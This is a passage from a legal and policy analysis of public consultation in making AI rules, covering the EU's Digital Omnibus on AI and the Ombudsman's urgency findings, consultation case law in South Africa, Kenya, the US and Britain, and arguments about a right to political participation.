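| Protocol 2 | Consult widely before proposing a law, except in exceptional urgency | Binding, but no known annulment |
| 2016 agreement | Assess significant impacts and consult as widely as possible | Can support a claim that legislators lacked information |
| Better Regulation rules | Hold a twelve-week consultation alongside an impact assessment | A finding of maladministration; success in court is doubtful |

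### Three urgent proposals, none of them about AI

Complaining to the Ombudsman is easier than going to the Court, because a complainant doesn't have to be personally affected. She can investigate and recommend changes, but she can't annul a law or make the Commission withdraw a proposal.

On November 25, 2025, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho issued a joint recommendation on three sets of complaints from civil society organisations. The complaints concerned Commission proposals on sustainability duties for large companies, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Commission had called each proposal urgent and skipped the impact assessment.

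| Proposal | Commission's grounds for urgency | Some of the Ombudsman's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Migrant smuggling, November 2023 | Rising migration and the needs of Europol, the EU police agency | No written record of the decision to skip the assessment |
| Farm policy, March 2024 | Farmers' protests, some of them violent | The Commission consulted only the four main farming organisations, and published its evidence seven months after the law was adopted |
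| Sustainability duties, February 2025 | Weak competitiveness and approaching compliance dates | Most of those invited to the main meetings came from industry, and the Commission couldn't explain how it chose them |

The Commission replied that its rules were policy tools that expressly allowed exceptions. It had a reasonable point about the farm proposal, which Parliament and the Council adopted within two months without substantial changes.

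The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission must be able to act quickly in a crisis, but she objected that it interpreted urgency so broadly that any situation could count as urgent if the political leadership decided it was. She noted that the Commission's own documents described simplifying sustainability rules as a "priority", which isn't the same as an emergency. She concluded that the shortcomings, taken together, amounted to maladministration. She recommended that the Commission define urgency, record who asks for an exemption and why, explain it in the proposal, and set up a procedure that keeps urgent law-making open and based on evidence.

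### The Commission's four parameters

In February 2026, the Commission agreed to record exemptions and publish its reasons, but on urgency it promised only to reflect on "more transparent parameters". It listed four in a communication that April, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026):

- actual or anticipated shocks or crises, including in the EU's external relations
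- the possible consequences of not acting immediately
- legal deadlines
- a political context that creates a need for urgent action

Outsiders can check whether a legal deadline exists, and they can at least argue about the consequences of delay. The fourth parameter, political context, is much harder to test, because a commissioner who wants a quick win can nearly always point to one. The complainants wanted to limit urgency to well-defined situations such as natural disasters and public health emergencies. They also objected that the commissioner who grants exemptions is also responsible for simplification, and so may judge requests about his own proposals.

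The Ombudsman closed the cases on June 23, 2026. She welcomed the Commission's overall response but found "political context" too vague. She doubted that the Commission's plan to rely mainly on calls for evidence in urgent cases was enough, since people answer such a call before they know which option the Commission prefers. She also noticed that the promised record-keeping seemed to cover only requests from departments, whereas in these three cases the instruction had come from the Commission's leadership.

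The European Ombudsman decided that further inquiries weren't justified until the Commission had revised its rules and applied them. The Commission had planned the revision for the first half of 2026, and it was still pending when she closed the cases. Two days later, she warned in her statement *Urgent decision-making procedures need further monitoring, says Ombudswoman* (2026) that urgent procedures could become the prevalent way of making EU law.

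### How the Commission prepared the AI amendment

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on November 19, 2025, six days before the Ombudsman's recommendation. An omnibus is a package of amendments to existing laws. This one mainly postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Those rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026.

The Digital Omnibus had less to do with frontier models. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable. But the AI Office became the sole supervisor of certain systems built on such models, and it can inspect companies and impose periodic penalties. The proposal would also have removed the Commission's power to give codes of practice, including the one for general-purpose models, general validity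 across the EU.

The European Commission listed several consultations in its explanatory memorandum. Three consultations on related subjects in spring 2025 drew 718 responses in total. A call for evidence on the whole digital package ran from September 16 to October 14 and drew 513 responses. A panel for small and medium-sized businesses received 106. The Commission also held bilateral meetings and a "reality check", at which participants described their experience of applying the rules.

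The Commission justified skipping the impact assessment by describing the amendments as "technical in nature", with no policy options that an assessment could meaningfully compare. In the Ombudsman's cases it had pleaded urgency, but it didn't do so in that part of the memorandum.

That is hard to accept given what the legislators did next. The Commission wanted the start date for the high-risk rules to depend on when technical standards became available, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The Commission also wanted to end the requirement that companies register systems they had judged not to be high-risk despite their use in a sensitive field, but the legislators kept a reduced form of registration. These were real alternatives with different effects, and the Commission could have compared them beforehand.

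### The case for speed

The Commission's best argument is the deadline. Under the original Act, companies would have had to meet the high-risk requirements before the standards explaining how to do so were ready. Caroli (2026) writes in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that this was widely considered unworkable for industry. Some member states also hadn't set up the authorities needed to approve the bodies that check products. The recitals to the adopted amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give the same delays as the reason the compliance burden was heavier than expected.

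Even with the shorter procedure, the changes entered into force on July 27, 2026, only six days before the deadline. Negotiators had reached a deal on May 7, and Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29, according to the Council of the EU (2026). If the September call for evidence had lasted twelve weeks, it would have ended on December 9, nearly three weeks after the Commission made its proposal. Companies might then have faced the original rules for a while before the EU suspended them.

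The Commission can also say that it consulted widely, since anyone could answer the call for evidence. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a research briefing for Parliament, most respondents strongly supported simplification. The Commission estimated savings of roughly €300 million to €430 million and maintained that people would keep the same level of protection. Elected legislators then debated the proposal for months, and the two parliamentary committees responsible backed their amended version by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions.

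### The case against

Critics reply that delaying safeguards is a substantive change. The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and a year for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market before the new dates may never have to comply unless companies significantly modify them. Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave hiring software as an example in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). A rejected applicant could therefore go without protection for much longer than the official delay.

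The evidence was also one-sided, according to *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank. The Commission calculated companies' savings but hardly considered what others might lose. For example, ending the registration duty would have saved about €100 per company, or €148,500 a year across the EU, but made it harder for authorities to find companies that had wrongly exempted themselves.

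Critics also object to the choice of participants. Those invited to the reality checks were mainly companies, according to ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026). Campaigners quoted by Soares found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. Those figures cover more than AI, so they are only background evidence. Niestadt, who works for Parliament's research service rather than a campaign group, also describes the consultations as "quite brief". In the call for evidence, business representatives asked for the high-risk rules to start later, while NGOs and individual citizens opposed a delay. Small businesses wanted guidance and support more than changes to the law.

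Nine organisations warn in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that companies can now treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to rewrite it. They also criticise the legislators for rushing in a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, though they accept that the harm is real. The ban wasn't in the Commission's proposal, so nobody could have commented on it in the call for evidence.

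The deadline is a good reason to have moved the dates quickly, but it doesn't explain why the registration duty or staff training had to change at the same speed. The EU had already separated dates from content in April 2025, when it passed a short law postponing the sustainability duties and left their content for later. The Commission had also announced a digital omnibus in its 2025 work programme, months before the call for evidence, so it probably had time for a twelve-week consultation over the spring and summer.

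The registration requirement was kept, which is a modest example of what more debate can achieve. ECNL credits civil society with saving it, and Parliament, the Council and the EU's data protection authorities had all objected to its removal. But the public register will no longer show why a company considers its system exempt.

### The Advisory Forum arrived too late

The AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum of outside members to advise the Commission and the member states' AI Board. The Forum could have scrutinised the omnibus before the Commission proposed it, but it didn't exist yet. According to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), its members were not selected until nine months after applications closed.

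The European Commission announced the Forum's members on June 1, 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It chose 174 from more than 700 applicants, and they sit alongside five permanent members, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2026). The Forum first met on June 19, three days after Parliament approved the amendment.

The Act requires balanced membership, but by ECNL's count only 36 of the 174, about a fifth, are organisations registered as non-profits. At its second meeting, on November 16, the Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights organisation and one from a data analytics company, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice, so the Forum may somewhat influence future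 guidance for frontier systems.

The Forum's absence in 2025 was bad practice but probably not a breach of the Act. The Commission must consult the Forum on a few matters, such as the technical specifications the Commission can issue when standards are missing. It does not have to consult the Forum before proposing to amend the Act.

### Could anyone still challenge the amendment?

By early December 2026, no complaint to the Ombudsman or court case about the preparation of the AI amendment was publicly known. Sergey Lagodinsky had complained to the Ombudsman, but about energy disclosures. When the proposal came out, Francine Cunningham, regulatory and public affairs director at the law firm Bird & Bird, told Euronews (2025) that she expected resistance because the omnibus process bypasses the usual assessments and consultations. The Jacques Delors Centre warned in March that a legal challenge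 was possible, but did not name anyone planning one.

The time limit for a direct challenge ran out in October. A national court can still ask the Court of Justice whether the amendment is valid, for example if a rejected job applicant relies on the original high-risk rules and the company relies on the delay. The applicant's best argument would be that legislators didn't know enough about how the delay would affect people's rights. The Commission would point to its staff working document, the original impact assessment of the AI Act and the months of debate in Parliament, and it would probably win given the ruling in the firearms case.

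A complaint to the Ombudsman looks more promising. Complainants generally have two years from learning the facts to complain, and must first raise the matter with the Commission. They could argue that the omnibus needed an impact assessment, and therefore twelve weeks of public consultation, because it had significant effects and there were options to compare. The Commission would answer that it consulted more openly than it had on farming, and that it never claimed an exemption for urgency.

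The planned revision may strengthen that answer. In its April communication, the Commission created a category of "targeted initiatives", which adjust a law without significantly altering its objectives, and it may apply its rules to them differently. It could easily describe the AI omnibus as one. A strict definition of urgency would then make little difference to the next amendment of the AI Act, because the Commission could call the amendment targeted rather than urgent.

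## When do national courts enforce a duty to consult?

No EU court appears to have annulled a law because the Commission failed to consult the public. South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down two statutes for a similar failure in 2006, and Kenyan judges regularly hear such claims. American courts enforce a duty to consult against agencies but not Congress, while British courts enforce one only where something specific, such as a statute or a promise, has created it. Canada's Supreme Court held in a case brought by the Mikisew Cree that its duty to consult doesn't apply to making statutes. Courts could therefore uphold a frontier AI rule in one country and strike it down in another, even if the consultation was the same.

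### South Africa struck down two statutes

Section 72(1)(a) of South Africa's constitution requires the National Council of Provinces, the upper house of Parliament, to "facilitate public involvement" in its legislative work. Similar sections bind the lower house and the nine provincial legislatures. The non-profit Doctors for Life International relied on this duty to challenge four health laws. It complained only about the upper house, which had decided that the provinces should hold public hearings on two of the bills but hadn't given them enough time.

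One of those bills changed the law on abortion, and the other regulated traditional healers. At least six provinces considered hearings on the healers' bill necessary, but only three of those held them. Gauteng invited healers' organisations to a committee meeting with at most a day's notice. The Northern Cape held its hearing after it had given its delegates their final voting instructions. The Eastern Cape asked for more time but didn't get it.

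In *Doctors for Life International v The Speaker of the National Assembly* (2006), the Constitutional Court of South Africa ruled against Parliament by eight votes to three. Justice Sandile Ngcobo's majority judgment relied partly on Article 25 of the Covenant. Because the article guarantees citizens the "opportunity" to take part in public affairs as well as the right, he reasoned that states must take positive steps to provide that opportunity. He then cited *Marshall*, the Mi'kmaq case, for the principle that each state's legal system determines how citizens take part. The Mi'kmaq had lost under that principle, but it helped the South African claimants because their constitution required legislatures to involve the public.

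Ngcobo therefore treated section 72 as a more specific version of the right in Article 25. He didn't hold that Article 25 alone could invalidate a statute, so the judgment is less useful in countries whose constitutions have no clause like section 72.

Many of his other reasons were also particular to South Africa. The constitution's preamble calls for government based on the will of the people, and its founding values include openness and accountability. Apartheid had denied most people any say in the law, and they had built their own participatory bodies to resist it. But his argument that open participation counters secret lobbying, and matters most to people with little wealth or influence, applies anywhere.

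On his reading, legislatures must give people a meaningful opportunity to take part and help them use it, for example with notice, information and public education. They can choose the method, as long as they act reasonably. What is reasonable depends on the law's importance, its effect on the public, its urgency, and the time and money available. Saving time and money doesn't by itself justify poor consultation. The court also gives weight to Parliament's own view of what is appropriate. Here that view counted against Parliament, because the upper house had told interested groups that there would be hearings.

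Under this test, the court invalidated two of the four laws, the healers' law and the abortion law, but gave Parliament 18 months to pass them again properly. The healers' law affected about 200,000 practitioners, whom officials had once dismissed as "witchdoctors", and the court held that such a law required adequate consultation with them. The court upheld a law on dental technicians even though the upper house had held no hearings, since nobody had shown much interest when the government published the bill. It dismissed the challenge to the fourth law, on sterilisation, because that law was still a bill when the case began.

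Ngcobo also limited who can bring such a case. Claimants must have tried and failed to be heard, and must go to court promptly. Anyone who boycotts a consultation therefore seriously risks losing the chance to challenge it. Under this rule, the Canadian groups that refused to take part in the AI "sprint" would have had to show that asking for a longer deadline and a better survey counted as a proper attempt to be heard.

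Justice Yacoob, joined by Justice Skweyiya, dissented. He argued that "public involvement" means something less than participation, and that the constitution sets out the steps for passing a bill in detail without mentioning a comment stage. He thought that inferring one undermined the legislature and the right to vote. Justice van der Westhuizen agreed that the bills were valid. He thought a court could enforce the duty to involve the public, but not by striking down a statute. Justice Sachs voted with the majority but left open whether every breach must invalidate a law.

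Yacoob's point about the text is good. But if no breach could invalidate a statute, a legislature in a hurry would lose little by ignoring the duty. The reasonableness test and the limits on who can sue also reduce the danger that judges will overturn laws over small mistakes.

The court has applied the judgment several times since. In *Land Access Movement of South Africa* (2016), it struck down a law that had reopened claims for land taken under racially discriminatory laws, even though the law's aim was popular with many of the people who had lost land. The upper house had allowed less than a month for its whole process, including provincial hearings, and the court found that timetable unreasonable.

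These constitutional clauses apply to legislatures. For regulators, the duty to consult comes mainly from the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act of 2000. When administrative action materially and adversely affects the public's rights, an official must choose a fair procedure, such as a public inquiry or notice and comment. South African judges have disagreed about whether making regulations always counts as administrative action. They can also review whether it was rational to leave someone out of a consultation. In *Albutt* (2010), the Constitutional Court held that the president had to hear victims before pardoning people for politically motivated crimes, because excluding the victims was not a rational way to pursue reconciliation.

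### Kenya applies the duty to almost everything

Kenya's 2010 constitution goes further than South Africa's. Article 10 makes participation of the people a national value that binds every state organ and public officer when they make or interpret law, or make or carry out policy. Article 118 requires Parliament to facilitate public participation in its work. It therefore matters little to a Kenyan claimant whether a rule came from a legislature or a regulator.

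The Supreme Court of Kenya set out its criteria for public consultation in *British American Tobacco Kenya PLC v Cabinet Secretary* (2019), a case about regulations made by the health minister. The company complained that officials had consulted the tobacco industry too little before imposing health warnings, disclosure duties and a 2% levy. The government replied that it had held public meetings in more than eight counties. The lower courts found this adequate, and the Supreme Court left that finding in place.

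Under the court's criteria, participation must be "real and not illusory", with reasonable notice and a reasonable opportunity to contribute. The decision-making body must arrange it, even if no statute explains how. People must be able to understand the subject, which may mean educating them first. The process must be transparent and inclusive, and must allow "balanced influence from the public in general". Written comments can be enough, and failing to hear one person doesn't by itself annul the result.

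Courts rarely require balanced influence. The EU's AI Office would have had difficulty meeting that requirement in the months when model developers had their own workshops and civil society groups didn't. The tobacco regulations also restricted contact between officials and the industry. The company called this discrimination, but the High Court and the Court of Appeal considered it justified, so a right to participate apparently doesn't include a right to private meetings.

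The Supreme Court of Kenya also endorsed earlier rulings that show how widely the duty applies. The Court of Appeal had held that, with limited exceptions, public bodies must allow participation when they buy goods and services. In a case about a county finance law, a High Court judge had said that it isn't enough for legislators to "tweet" about a bill, and that they should also use radio in local languages and places where people already gather, such as churches, mosques and public meetings.

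Kenyan courts have disagreed about what Parliament must do after it receives public comments. In 2023, Parliament took comments on a finance bill and then added or changed 21 sections. In November that year, the High Court struck down several parts of the resulting act, including a housing levy, but left most of it in force. The Court of Appeal declared the entire act unconstitutional on July 31, 2024. It held that the 21 sections had needed another round of public participation, and that Parliament must give reasons for accepting or rejecting the public's proposals.

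While it considered the case, Kenya's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that had declared the 2023 Finance Act unconstitutional. Going back to the previous tax law would have taken time and required refunds the government had not budgeted for, according to JURIST's *Kenya Supreme Court stays judgement declaring 2023 Finance Act unconstitutional* (2024).

In October 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the Court of Appeal on both points. In its summary of *The Cabinet Secretary for the National Treasury and Planning & 4 Others* (2024), the court accepted that 19 of the 21 changes were substantive. But it held that requiring another round of participation was unreasonable, because Parliament had made the changes in response to participation and a finance bill has to pass quickly. It also held that Parliament has no express duty to give reasons, though as good practice it should have a reasonable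 way of considering what people tell it. A committee report on the bill was enough. The court struck down three sections, but only because they didn't belong in a finance bill.

This is a sensible rule when legislators improve a bill because of a public comment. It's less convincing when the change comes from a private conversation with a company, and the summary doesn't explain how a court should tell the difference. The judges recommended that Parliament publish every version of a bill, which would make unexplained changes easier to spot. They also recommended a statute on public participation.

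### The United States makes agencies consult, but not Congress

In 1915 the US Supreme Court rejected a constitutional right to be heard on general rules. Colorado officials had ordered a 40% increase in the valuation of all taxable property in Denver, and a property owner argued in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* that they should have heard from it first. Justice Holmes replied that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it's impracticable to give everyone a direct voice, and that people are protected by their power over those who make the rule. Seven years earlier, the court had required a hearing for Denver landowners charged individually for paving a street, so the constitutional right to be heard applies when officials single out a few people.

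*Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) is closer to the disputes over AI. Minnesota required its public colleges to discuss policy with representatives chosen by the teachers' union. Instructors who didn't belong to the union objected to being shut out. The Supreme Court held that they had no constitutional right to make officials listen. The state could choose its advisers, and the instructors remained free to speak elsewhere. On this reasoning, a campaign group can't use the First Amendment to get into a meeting between the White House and AI companies.

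The federal constitution does not require Congress to hold hearings, and Czapanskiy and Manjoo (2008) found no other authority requiring it to seek public input. But Ngcobo cited research from the 1990s showing that nine state legislatures had to hold public hearings on every bill.

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US federal agencies to use notice and comment for binding rules. The notice can describe the subject instead of giving the draft text, and the agency must publish a short statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. Judges have added a duty to answer significant comments. They also require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that people could have anticipated it. If the agency skips these steps, a court can set the rule aside or send it back to the agency.

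The section doesn't set a minimum comment period, but a very short one may not hold up in court. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled against the Labor Department, which had allowed ten days for comments on suspending its rules for foreign farm workers. The short deadline wasn't the department's only mistake, because it had also refused to consider comments on the merits of the rules.

Several exceptions matter for frontier AI:

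- **Guidance.** An agency can issue policy statements and interpretations of existing law without taking comments. If it treats a guidance document as binding, a court may decide that the document is really a rule.
- **Military and foreign affairs.** These functions are exempt, which could cover some rules on military AI or agreements with China.
- **Good cause.** An agency can skip the procedure if it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts interpret this narrowly, but a newly discovered way to misuse a model might qualify.
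- **Grants and contracts.** Section 553 doesn't apply to these, so the government can set some conditions for AI companies as a customer, although a separate statute requires comments on significant procurement rules.

Congress can also exempt rules from section 553 or replace it with a different requirement. The statute behind export controls exempts them, which helps explain how the Commerce Department could put its January 2025 controls on model weights into effect before taking comments. The department's 2024 proposal to make frontier developers report large training runs relied on the Defense Production Act. Rules under that act are also exempt from section 553, but the act normally requires a comment period of at least 30 days, and the department allowed 30.

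Executive orders fall outside section 553 because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president isn't an "agency". If an order tells an agency to make a binding regulation, the agency usually has to take comments on that regulation. The June 2026 order on frontier models instead told agencies to design a voluntary framework, which isn't a binding rule because companies are free to ignore it. The same is true of the White House accord and the testing agreements. A challenger would need evidence that joining wasn't really voluntary, for instance that officials punished companies that declined.

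### Britain looks for a statute, a promise or a practice

British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament because ministers failed to consult on it. They can quash regulations and other decisions by ministers or regulators, but there is no general duty to consult on those either. The High Court confirmed this in 2014, when it rejected an argument by distant relatives of Richard III that the government should have consulted widely about where to rebury him.

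Most duties to consult come from statutes, but a promise or past practice can also create one. The British government had promised "the fullest public consultation" before it changed its policy on nuclear power, and in 2007 Greenpeace persuaded the High Court that the consultation which followed was seriously flawed and therefore unlawful. In 1984 the House of Lords accepted that staff at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, would normally have been entitled to consultation before the government banned them from joining unions, because it had regularly consulted them in the past. The staff still lost, because the government persuaded the judges that consultation would have endangered national security. A government could make a similar argument about AI models with dangerous cyber capabilities.

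Once a duty exists, four criteria determine whether the consultation was fair. They come from *Gunning* (1985), a dispute over school closures in the London borough of Brent:

1. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
3. It must allow adequate time.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account before deciding.

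The Supreme Court endorsed these criteria in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Central government had cut funding for council tax relief by 10%, and Haringey proposed to cover the shortfall by reducing poorer residents' relief. Its consultation document didn't mention that the council could instead raise council tax, cut services or use its reserves. Only about 20 of the 1,287 responses mentioned any other way to find the money.

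The court unanimously declared the consultation unlawful because the council should have briefly described the alternatives and explained why it had rejected them. But the court didn't order a new consultation, which it considered disproportionate by then. The ruling also didn't reverse the cut in the appellant's relief.

Lord Wilson based the result on fairness, while Lord Reed based it on the statute, whose aim was to let the public take part in the council's decision. According to Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014), Lord Wilson saw three purposes in consultation: better decisions, avoiding a sense of injustice, and respect for democracy. Lord Reed's approach may be more useful for AI rules, because a compute threshold affects the public too indirectly for most people to complain that it treats them unfairly. But his approach works only if Parliament has included a duty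 to consult in the statute.

Even a loosely worded duty to consult can limit officials' choice of whom to consult. In 2020 ministers relaxed safeguards for children in care because of the pandemic. The statute required them to consult whoever they considered appropriate. They spoke informally to care providers and local authorities, but not to the Children's Commissioner or other groups representing the children. The Court of Appeal held that leaving these groups out was unlawful. An AI regulator that consulted only developers under a similar clause would struggle to defend that decision in court.

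### One closed consultation in four courts

| Country | Main source of the duty | Who must consult | What is enough | Usual result of a serious breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Constitution for legislatures, a statute for officials | Legislatures, and often regulators | A reasonable opportunity to take part | The law is invalid, often after a delay |
| Kenya | Constitution | Legislatures and all public bodies | Reasonable notice and opportunity, with balanced influence | The measure is invalid, possibly after a delay |
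| United States | Statute | Federal agencies, but not Congress or the president | Published notice, comments and answers to significant ones | The court sets the rule aside or returns it to the agency |
| United Kingdom | Statute, promise or past practice | Ministers and public bodies that have such a duty | The four *Gunning* criteria | The court quashes the decision or declares it unlawful |

Suppose a statute lets a regulator decide which AI models are powerful enough that their developers must report safety tests, but doesn't mention consultation. The regulator emails a draft to six large developers, gives them ten days to reply, and issues a binding threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A small developer that now has to report and a campaign group that wanted a lower threshold both go to court.

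In Kenya, both would probably win. The regulator gave the public no notice, and a process open only to six companies can hardly allow balanced influence. The main uncertainty is how a judge would treat a technical rule that directly binds only a few firms. The regulator could argue that such a rule needs less participation than a tax, and that a defect in the consultation doesn't automatically invalidate the rule.

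In the United States, the small developer would very likely win unless an exception applied, because the regulator never published a proposal. The court might not hear the campaign group's case, because federal courts require a concrete injury and losing the chance to comment isn't enough by itself. A group that fears a future catastrophe from an unreported model would struggle to show such an injury. American law therefore protects companies that object to a burden better than members of the public who wanted a stricter rule.

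The result in South Africa is harder to predict. *Doctors for Life* wouldn't apply directly, since a regulator isn't a legislature. The small developer could rely on the administrative justice statute, but would have to show that the threshold affects the rights of the public and not just its own interests. The campaign group could argue, as in *Albutt*, that the regulator couldn't rationally protect the public without hearing from anyone outside the industry. Both have a reasonable chance of success, though the developer's is probably better.

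In Britain, both would probably lose if the statute was silent and the regulator had not promised to consult. They would have a better chance if it had published its earlier drafts for comment, because they could point to an established practice. If the statute required consultation with "appropriate" people, they would have a good case, as the ruling on children in care shows. Even then, the court would normally have to refuse a remedy if it was highly likely that proper consultation would have made no substantial difference.

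The answers depend on the kind of rule the government uses. If the legislature had put the threshold in a statute after the same ten days, South African and Kenyan courts could strike it down, but American and British courts couldn't. If officials had agreed the threshold with developers in a voluntary accord, a challenge would be difficult everywhere. It would have the best chance in Kenya, because Article 10 covers public policy decisions whatever form they take.

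### Has anyone challenged an AI policy on this ground?

No court is publicly known to have struck down an AI policy or bill from 2025 or 2026 for lack of participation. The nearest case comes from Kenya and concerns digital work more than AI. The organisation Oversight Lab and 35 other petitioners challenged the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, with support from content moderators and ride-hailing drivers. They feared the bill would make it harder to sue multinational companies that outsource work to Kenya. They had sent comments to the Senate but felt senators had ignored them, according to Radio Generation's *High Court rules Business Laws (Amendment) Bill challenge is premature*.

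The judge dismissed the case because the bill still had to pass the National Assembly, which could change or reject it. South Africa's Constitutional Court had dismissed the challenge to the sterilisation law on similar grounds. It makes sense for courts to wait, but claimants then usually have to challenge a law after it has passed, when the government can argue that striking it down would be disruptive.

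In another Kenyan petition, this one about AI, three activists asked the High Court to halt the use of "high-risk" systems, and the judge refused to do so before hearing from the government, according to iAfrica's *Kenyan Activists Seek Court Halt on Deployment of “High-Risk” AI Systems*. The activists complain that Kenya has too few rules on AI, not that officials made rules without consulting the public.

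South Africa's government avoided a possible dispute over its draft national AI policy by withdrawing it. It published the draft on April 10, 2026 and gave the public 60 days to comment (Fasken, *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment*, 2026). News24 then discovered that several of the academic journals cited in the draft didn't exist. The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026). He announced the withdrawal in April, and the formal notice followed on June 12 (ITWeb, 2026). Nobody had to sue, because outsiders checked the references while the government could still withdraw the draft.

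## Does a right to participate imply a duty to consult?

South African and Kenyan judges can strike down a law for poor consultation because their constitutions require public involvement. In most other countries, campaigners have to derive the duty from something more general, usually the right to take part in public affairs. Their argument has five steps:

1. People have a right to take part in public affairs.
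2. Making frontier AI rules is part of public affairs.
3. Elections alone don't let people take part effectively in making these rules.
4. Consultation is necessary for people to take part effectively.
5. So states must consult the public before they make frontier AI rules.

The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that a right to take part is a right to take part effectively. Without it, a government could accept the first premise and still claim that holding an election every five years is enough.

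The conclusion has three versions. In the strong version, a state must consult on every frontier AI rule, and people can enforce this duty in court. In the moderate version, the duty covers major rules, with exceptions that the legislature writes down in advance. In the weak version, people must have some real channel for influencing the rules, but the government may choose one other than consultation, so this version could be true even if the strong one is false.

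All three are claims about what governments owe people, whatever the law currently says. Since the UN Human Rights Committee held in *Marshall* that affected groups can't choose how they participate, even the moderate duty would usually need a statute to be legally binding.

### Waldron and the "right of rights"

In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls the right to take part in making laws "the right of rights". He argues that rights and democracy rest on the same view of people. When we give someone rights, we trust them to think responsibly about how their interests relate to other people's, and anyone who can do that is fit to help govern. A defender of human rights therefore can't consistently dismiss ordinary voters as too selfish to have a say.

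This supports the first premise. It also supports the unstated assumption, because Waldron thinks an unequal or inadequate process compromises both rights and democracy. But he allows representation to be complicated and indirect, as long as people take part "somehow, through some mechanism" on basically equal terms. A country could arguably meet that standard without ever publishing a draft rule for comment.

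Waldron would also resist part of the strong conclusion. He disputes Ronald Dworkin's view that a democracy loses nothing when unelected judges can overrule its legislature. He objects even when the judges are protecting rights that belong to the democratic process itself, which some theorists treat as an exception because they think such judges are only keeping democracy in working order. On his view, a court that strikes down a statute because legislators consulted badly, as South Africa's did in *Doctors for Life*, still takes a decision away from elected representatives. His objection is much weaker when a court quashes a regulator's threshold, because the judge may be enforcing a duty that the legislature itself imposed.

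Philosophers disagree about how widely the right applies. As *Is there a human right to democracy* explains, John Rawls thought that justice within a society required an equal right to take part in making its laws, but left that right off his short list of human rights for all peoples. Fabienne Peter (2013), in *The Human Right to Political Participation*, argues that even a minimal list should include political participation, which she distinguishes from a right to democracy. She would also extend it to international and global decisions. This dispute matters less in countries that have ratified the Covenant, because they have already accepted the right.

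The second premise is easy to accept for regulations and executive orders, which are plainly exercises of public power. Companies' own policies are harder.

### What elections leave out

The obvious objection to the third premise is that voters have already chosen people to decide for them. Legislators have to weigh AI against other priorities, such as schools and hospitals, while someone commenting on a compute threshold does not. Voters can also replace legislators who get the threshold wrong.

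Elections, however, reveal very little about voters' views on specific rules. Suppose an election involves only ten yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether AI developers need a licence. Voters could hold 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different combinations of views, but they may have only two or three serious candidates to choose from. Most will probably vote based on some other issue, so the winner learns almost nothing about their views on licences. Unelected officials also decide many of the details later. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* points out that agencies draft rules between elections with limited direct public involvement.

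In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) offers a more precise test. She objects to "blind deference", which means accepting someone's political decisions with no reason to expect that they will match the ones you would make if you were well informed. She accepts delegation. A voter who knows nothing about training compute isn't deferring blindly if she picks a candidate because he shares her attitude to risk, but she would be if she picked by tossing a coin.

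Elections do reasonably well on this test when parties tell voters what AI laws they plan to pass. They do badly with the classified decisions under the June 2026 order, because hardly any voters could have predicted which models those decisions would cover. So the third premise is true of some frontier AI rules and doubtful for others, which is already a problem for the strong conclusion, because it covers all of them.

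Lafont also argues that the losing side is owed an answer that addresses its reasons. In her example, a mother who is certain that her son is wrong about texting while driving still owes him such an answer, so that he can come to accept the rule instead of merely obeying it. By the same reasoning, a regulator that rejects a comment owes the commenter an answer even if 95% of the public disagrees with the comment. The commenter can then use the regulator's reasons to reopen the argument.

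### When only one means will do

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a right can require a result without requiring any particular way of reaching it. For example, a defendant has a right to follow her own trial, and a court can usually secure this in several ways, such as explaining the procedure or giving her a lawyer who will. But if she is deaf and communicates only in sign language, those methods don't work, so the same right requires the court to provide an interpreter.

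If a state can satisfy the right to participate by consulting the public or by other means, it doesn't have to consult unless the other means would fail.

Alternatives to consultation on frontier AI rules include legislative hearings, public debate and deliberative panels. Whether they are adequate depends on how officials make the rule, as three hypothetical ways of setting the same threshold show.

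| How officials set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations | How else people can take part | Is consultation the only adequate means? |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators debate it openly for six months as part of a bill | Hearings, amendments and contact with representatives | No |
| A regulator announces its plan three months ahead but takes no comments | Public debate and pressure on legislators, though the regulator needn't answer | Arguable |
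| A regulator issues it without warning, with immediate effect | Nothing before the decision | Yes, unless there is an emergency |

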